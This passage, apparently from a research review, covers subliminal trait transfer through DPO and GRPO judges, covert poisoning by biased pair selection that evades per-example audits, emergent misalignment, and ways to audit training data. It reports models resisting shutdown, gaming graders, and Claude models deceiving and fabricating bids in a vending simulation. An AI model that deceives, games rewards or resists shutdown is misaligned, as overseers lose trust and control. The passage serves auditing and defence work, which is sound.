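The researchers used the continuation with the highest value as the preferred answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer, then trained the student on these pairs with DPO. In multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points relative to a control. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell by 7.9 points. With the normal labels, the preference for lions rose by 9.5 points. The effect was weakest for pandas. SFT on only the preferred answers had much less effect, raising the preference for cats by 0.9 points.

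The paper describes a label as one bit of information, but the judge had more influence than that because it also determined which two of the five answers formed the pair. There are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five answers, which is about 4.3 bits. Shi and colleagues choose their DPO pairs in the same way, though their judge gives written verdicts.

The set-up also made transfer easier, because subtracting the neutral score isolates the judge's preference for cats. An attacker could do this deliberately, though a developer wouldn't do it by accident. A related technique, logit-linear selection, scores the pairs in an existing preference dataset in a similar way and keeps those that best fit a hidden prompt. Feng and colleagues used it to give a student a preference for owls from pairs in public datasets such as Stack Exchange. Every pair was genuine and only the selection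 was biased, so an auditor who checked each pair would find nothing wrong. SALVE reliably recovered the hidden prompt from such selections.

### Transfer through a judge's scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subtraction and used GRPO. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers for 80 training steps, with eight lists per prompt. The judge was the student's own base model, given a preference for one animal through either a system prompt or fine-tuning. The reward was the log probability that the judge assigned to the list.

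A policy trained this way changes in many ways unrelated to animals, such as learning the required format. The researchers therefore paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal, and compared the two trained students. They did this for two student models, two ways of creating the preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, a total of 48 settings. They excluded two settings because the untrained student wrote too few valid lists.

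In 17 of the remaining 46 settings, the students' preferences moved toward their judges' animals, at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is expected to be a false alarm. These effects were small. The probability of one animal's name relative to the other's differed between the paired students by 2% to 18%. The animals that students named in sampled answers changed in only two settings, and neither change was reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of settings they had tested.

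To check that the judges' preferences caused the effect, Kim and Choi scored each list with both judges and trained on the average of the two scores. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared in both settings tested.

### Why some preferences transfer and others don't

Their explanation can be worked through in three steps, here with an elephant judge and a tiger judge.

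1. For each list, take the advantage that GRPO would compute from the elephant judge's scores, subtract the one from the tiger judge's scores, and halve the result. Call this $d$. It is positive for lists that the elephant judge favours more.
2. Work out how much the student's preference for elephants over tigers would rise if training made that list more probable. Call this $k$. It can be positive or negative, because the same weights affect both.
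3. Multiply $d$ by $k$ for each list and add up the results. The total is roughly proportional to how far the first update moves the two students' preferences apart.

In this invented example, the same judges score the same lists for two different students:

| List | $d$ | $k$, student A | $d \times k$ | $k$, student B | $d \times k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +3 | +0.6 | +2 | +0.4 |
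| 2 | +0.1 | +1 | +0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −2 | +0.2 | +1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −2 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +1.3 | | 0 |

Student A moves toward elephants and Student B doesn't, although their judges are equally biased. The preference transfers when $d$ and $k$ have a positive covariance, meaning that the lists the judge favours tend to push the student toward the judge's animal.

The reasons for $d$ were mundane. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and they slightly preferred larger or smaller numbers depending on which animal was in the prompt. Telling the judge to hate the animal left the number preferences largely unchanged.

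This also explains the results with other judges. The scores from a judge of the other model family still reflected its animal preference, but the lists it scored higher did not push the student toward that animal. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting with such judges, or with judges of 8 billion parameters, even those from the student's own family. They could have missed a small effect, but the average effect across settings was clearly weaker than with a judge that shared the student's base model.

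The researchers then gave the judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers instead of for animals. The students still wrote only lists, and each of the 12 settings had 40 pairs of runs. By the end, transfer was reliable in six settings, but in two of those the student had moved away from the judge's preference. A judge that preferred harshness produced the largest effect. In three settings, the student's forced choices about its own manner shifted with the judge, by at most about one percentage point.

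A developer can measure $d$ and $k$ before training. In these 12 settings, the three where $d$ and $k$ were least aligned showed no transfer, and the other nine all began to move in the predicted direction. The measurements were less useful for predicting the end of the run, because $k$ changes as the policy trains. Someone also has to name the trait to test for.

### What this means for each kind of reward

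Kim and Choi's reward, a judge's log-probability for the whole list, is much finer-grained than the verdicts that most developers use. So only part of the following table rests on direct experiments, and the rest is inference from them:

| Training method | How a hidden trait could reach the policy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | The policy copies the author's tokens | Experiments, with the strongest effects when both share a base model |
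| DPO on a judge's choices | The judge selects which answers to reinforce | Experiments, with uneven results across animals |
| A judge's log-probability | The judge ranks the policy's own answers | Experiments, with small effects from the student's own base model |
| A learned preference model | The network learns a tilt in the labels, then ranks the policy's answers | Inference |
| The reference's log-probability | The update makes the author's tokens more probable | Inference |
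| Word or keyword overlap | Answers closer to the author's wording score higher | Inference |
| A judge with a reference or rubric | The judge's leaning changes a few close verdicts | Inference |

Rewards based on the log-probability of the reference probably carry nearly the same risk as SFT, where the effect is strongest. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training with these rewards on long answers effectively became SFT.

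Overlap rewards are harder to judge. Kim and Choi's reasoning doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so $d$ could be the difference between scores against two authors' references. That difference would often be large, because two correct references can share few words, but most of it would vary randomly from prompt to prompt and cancel out. Only a consistent bias in the author's wording could build up. Scoring only keywords leaves less room for such a bias, as does using references from several unrelated models, which Chang and colleagues did for other reasons.

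A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts on a rubric should pass on less of any bias or hidden trait than one that reports an exact log-probability, because a slight leaning rarely turns a no into a yes. But coarse scores may not prevent transfer. Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with their ranks and detected no change in transfer in the two settings they tested. GRPO would also magnify a single flipped verdict if all the other answers in the group tied.

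A developer's easiest precaution is to choose reference authors and judges that don't share a base model with the policy. Developers often do the opposite and use a model to judge or write criteria for its own descendants, as in the *DR Tulu* run, where Qwen3-8B did both. The precaution would not stop the faint but readable traces found in phantom transfer, which can pass between different models.

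Overlap rewards do have the advantage of being easier to test for inherited traits than judges are. An auditor can have an unrelated model write a second set of references, rescore the policy's logged answers with the same formula, and see which answers gain from the original author's wording. Testing a judge the same way requires a second judge that differs only in the suspected trait, and an auditor who doesn't know the trait can't build one.

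## How well people can predict a model's behaviour by reading its training examples

Reading a training target helps oversight only if the reader can predict what the model will learn from it. This looks easy for the medicine reference, because the model will learn to recommend 5 mg twice a day. Unintended changes in the model's behaviour are harder to predict. Some come from a few bad examples among thousands, and others from examples that all look fine.

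### How many examples an auditor has to read

Suppose that a share $p$ of the references contain a visible fault, such as a wrong dose. A random sample of $n$ references includes at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Share of bad examples | Examples to read | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
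| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |

The size of the dataset hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. But the formula assumes that the auditor recognizes every bad example. If they miss half of them, they have to read 598 examples instead of 299.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. An earlier Claude model summarized the transcripts and rated how concerning they were, and researchers then read summaries and related transcripts. In about one episode in 1,000, Opus 4.8 considered how it might please a grader by doing something other than what the task was meant to achieve. Someone who read 300 random transcripts would have had only a 26% chance of seeing this even once. The transcripts were records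 of behaviour rather than references, but the same calculation applies to reading references.

The formula doesn't help when no example is bad on its own, because $p$ is then zero and an auditor can read every example individually without finding anything.

### Harmless examples that add up

In a 2026 podcast interview with Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on 90 harmless-looking facts about one person, such as a favourite soup or composer. Together the facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify as him. A reviewer who checked each fact separately for harm would have approved all 90, though one who read them together might have recognized Hitler.

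*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites two other well-known cases. Models trained on insecure code became misaligned in conversations unrelated to code, and models trained on outdated bird names answered as if they lived in the 19th century.

One explanation is that the model learns a persona. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, and the weight changes that make the model act like such a character also affect its other answers. As evidence, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier finding that models did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts said the insecure code was for teaching. Other researchers attribute the effects to ordinary learning that depends on the data's structure, or to the geometry of the model's internal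 representations. Each explanation implies a way to predict side effects, but there are too few known cases to test them properly.

The result with teaching prompts shows that the same answer can teach a model different things depending on the prompt, so an auditor should always review references together with their prompts.

### A reading test with machine-learning researchers

Ye and colleagues tested how well people can predict side effects. They used 64 datasets of about 150 prompts and answers, each known to induce at least one of eight behaviours in a model after SFT. The behaviours included resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and adopting a 19th-century persona. Twenty-five machine-learning researchers each read nine datasets and chose, from the list of eight, the behaviour that training would induce. One of the nine was an attention check with an obvious answer.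 Four people failed it, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions.

Many datasets turned out to induce several behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted any of them as a correct answer. They also report a stricter score that accepts only the target behaviour, the one for which each dataset had been chosen:

| Who predicted | Any induced behaviour | Target behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
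| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance on both measures. The language model did far better, although larger models weren't always better than smaller ones.

The scores in the first column overstate everyone's skill at prediction. About 67% of the datasets made the trained model resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time without reading anything would have beaten the researchers. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed to identify the target behaviour, it usually gave this answer too. Ye and colleagues suspect that almost any of this training makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it used to answer with disclaimers or refusals. The stricter score is therefore a better measure of how much people learned from reading.

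Participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset. They saw ten examples at first and opened more in 35% of trials. A professional auditor would take longer but would not have the participants' list of eight possible answers. Participants' accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they had some awareness of the difficulty.

These datasets were also harder than average, because they came from a collection of 6,575 that Ye and colleagues had assembled for their surprising side effects. Among the 64, people scored 24 points above chance on those that language models found easiest and only 5 points above on the hardest. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, which contradicts the chart.) The 63% is therefore not an estimate of how well people would do on a typical dataset. And because every dataset had a side effect, the test can't show how often readers would wrongly predict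 a side effect from a dataset that has none.

The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues retrained the model. They found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets induced their target behaviour in all five other models they tried, the largest with 14 billion parameters. The figure was 53% for the datasets whose effects language models predicted least accurately. Most of these effects therefore come from the data rather than from quirks of one small model, so a good enough reader could in principle predict them.

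### Business training that made Claude less honest

According to Anthropic, the training of its commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 included material on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. The company later found that this material had unintentionally contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it from the training of Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 did not repeat the misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, but it also earned less. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the High setting, the balances were $5,787 and $7,971. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The missing material may not explain the whole drop, because the two models differ in other ways, but it seems to have taught a useful skill along with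 the dishonesty.

Training a model to bargain against opponents also taught it to deceive, which is not surprising in hindsight. Anthropic has not released the training material, so outsiders can't check whether a careful reader would have predicted this. Ye and colleagues call the material a dataset, while Anthropic refers to "training environments", a term that suggests reinforcement learning but doesn't confirm it.

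Finding and removing the harmful training material did not prevent similar behaviour in a later model, though the cause may have been different. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record in the simulation while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

### Screening data before training

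The easiest way to screen training data is to have a language model read it and guess the side effects. Ye and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 list four possible side effects for each dataset in their collection, without a list to choose from. At least one guess matched the target behaviour for 81% of the datasets. That is a good result on data selected to be surprising, but most of the guesses for any dataset will be wrong, and a developer would have to test all of them.

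Another approach uses the model that the developer plans to train. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run each training example through the untrained model and record its internal activations at the last token. They average these over the examples to get a vector $h$, then add it to the model's activations $a$ while the model answers test questions:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha h$$

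The size of the push is $\alpha$. If the altered model starts to favour pandas, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect.

They tested this on four datasets meant to give a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a particular favourite. People and language models had already removed anything that seemed related to the favourite. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o both found nothing in any of the four. The table shows how often the model named the favourite:

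| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third gets the direction right but misses most of a very large change, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. Training on ordinary data lowered the New York figure even further, to 0.8%. The dataset may therefore have raised the figure slightly, as predicted, while something else about the training lowered it by much more. A method that uses only the data's average activations can't detect that second effect.

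Even the good predictions are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. An auditor who had not yet trained the model would not know which value to trust. For Reagan, values of 1 and 2 gave predictions of about 15% to 21%. At 3, the prediction fell to between 0% and 12%, because a value that large made the model write nonsense.

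The method took about 450 seconds on one chip, while training took 28 minutes on the New York data and 42 minutes on the panda data. With datasets this small, an auditor who has the starting model could train a copy and measure its behaviour instead of relying on an uncertain prediction, but would still have to decide which behaviours to test.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) screen preference pairs without first naming the behaviour they are looking for. Like Movva and colleagues, they use sparse autoencoders to find features that separate preferred answers from rejected ones. They applied the method to Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules) than it had been after SFT.

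They also tested ways to stop a model from learning an unwanted trait once someone has found it. They rewrote answers for 5% of the prompts in the SFT data to show a trait such as overconfidence, and did the same for 5% of the preference data. One remedy was to subtract a score for the trait from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly the answer shows the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty and two other remedies reduced the traits substantially. Deleting the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for traits spread through the whole answer, such as cheerfulness.

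### Tracing behaviour back to examples

After a model misbehaves, an auditor can try to trace the behaviour to the training examples responsible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this training data attribution and describes two kinds. One searches for training text that matches the model's output. The other uses gradients to estimate how each example changed the model, so it can find influential examples that look nothing like the output.

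Paulo and colleagues tested the second kind on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. SFT on these examples made a 7-billion-parameter model give misaligned answers to 45% of their test questions, most of which had nothing to do with careers. From a sample of its answers, they computed the direction $u$ in which the weights would have to move to make misaligned answers more likely. For each training example, they also computed the direction $v$ in which training on it moves the weights. A simple measure of the example's influence is how closely the two directions agree:

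$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A more elaborate version, which also takes into account how the effects of different weights interact, worked slightly better. To check the scores, the researchers removed a fifth of the examples and trained the model again, with 12 runs for each choice of examples:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
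| The most influential fifth | About 40% |
| The least influential fifth | Almost 55% |
| The most harmful fifth, according to a safety classifier | No significant change |
| The least harmful fifth, according to the classifier | About 47% |

Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, so the attribution scores clearly contain information. But removing the most influential fifth left most of the problem in place. Attribution would help a developer decide which examples to look at first but would be a poor way to clean a dataset.

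A reviewer reading these examples would have rejected them all as bad advice, but how harmful each one looked only weakly predicted how much damage it did. Length and training loss also predicted little. The most influential examples differed from one model to another, so researchers can't make one list of dangerous examples for every model.

*Concept Influence* (2026) found that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced misalignment in every setting it tested. It also found that part of a dataset can be less safe than the whole. Training a model on all of an insecure-code dataset gave it an "evil" score of about 1%, but training on only the most influential examples gave a score about ten times as high. A developer who reuses part of an audited dataset should therefore test the model again.

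Unlike screening, attribution can be used only after someone has trained the model and noticed what is wrong with it, because attribution starts from the trained model's answers.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes prediction easier

All the measured accuracies above come from SFT or preference data, where the model trains on the text the auditor reads. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers instead.

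This could make side effects harder to predict. The reference-trained Qwen models began many answers with "Certainly!", though that opening was almost absent from their references. It could also make some side effects rarer, since a policy that never copies a reference is less likely to reproduce its incidental details. Only an experiment could settle this, and a fair one would train one copy of a model with SFT and another with GRPO on the same references, then have the same people predict how each would behave.

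Reinforcement learning can have broad side effects. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* notes that hacking rewards during training has been enough to make models generally misaligned. An auditor reading a scoring rule might notice that a policy could cheat it, but still not expect a policy that cheats on coding tests to behave badly elsewhere.

The essay also mentions a remedy called inoculation prompting. Bhalla and colleagues explain that the developer adds a prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and removes the prompt afterwards. The model can learn to associate the behaviour with the prompt, which makes it less likely to adopt the behaviour in general. This is probably also why insecure code did less harm when the prompts gave teaching as the reason for it. But inoculation prompting can mislead an auditor, because training prompts with instructions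 to cheat look like evidence of wrongdoing when they may be a safeguard. The developer therefore has to record why they are there.

Some effects of reinforcement learning are easy to predict from a written target because their cause is in the criteria and weights. When 90% of a rubric's weight rewards answers for including things, a reader can predict that answers will get longer, as they did for the medical policies trained on RubricHub. Nobody has yet measured how often people who read rubrics before training predict such effects correctly.

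### Who can read the targets

An auditor's options depend on what the developer hands over:

| Method | What the auditor needs | When it works | Must the auditor name the behaviour first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample | A random sample of examples | Before training | No |
| Guesses by a language model | The examples | Before training | No |
| Comparing features of preference pairs | All the pairs | Before training | No |
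| Adding average activations | The examples and the starting model's weights | Before training | Yes |
| Training a copy | The examples, the starting model and the training settings | Before the main run | Yes |
| Attribution by gradients | The examples and the trained model's weights | After training | Yes |

When developers publish their training data, outsiders can use every row. This allowed Bhalla and colleagues to find the weakness in Dolci, and Chang and colleagues to count how rarely "Certainly!" occurred in the Tulu 3 references. Ye and colleagues have released their 6,575 datasets, so anyone can use them to test new ways of predicting side effects.

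The largest developers disclose much less. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 has more than 240 pages, mostly about tests of the finished model. A short passage on the training data lists public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It mentions that crowd workers help through "preference selection", but not what they prefer. Anthropic also publishes Claude's constitution, which describes the values it wants the model to have, and says that this document directly shapes the model's behaviour. But an outsider can't tell from the constitution how a particular answer was scored in training, just as OpenAI's Model Spec didn't show how much weight users' thumbs-up ratings had.

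Outside testers get early access to some models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 4.8 for signs that it would sabotage safety research and found no spontaneous attempts. This is useful evidence about the model, but every method in the table requires access to more than the model's answers.

The outside auditors that six large companies are to hire under the White House accord of September 2026 could change this, but only if their contracts let them see reward data. An auditor who receives only policies and test results could confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but could not tell what its models are being trained toward. To use the methods above, the auditor would need the references or criteria with their prompts, the exact scoring set-up, and a secure way to run experiments on the company's computers, since few companies will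 let an auditor take a copy of the weights.
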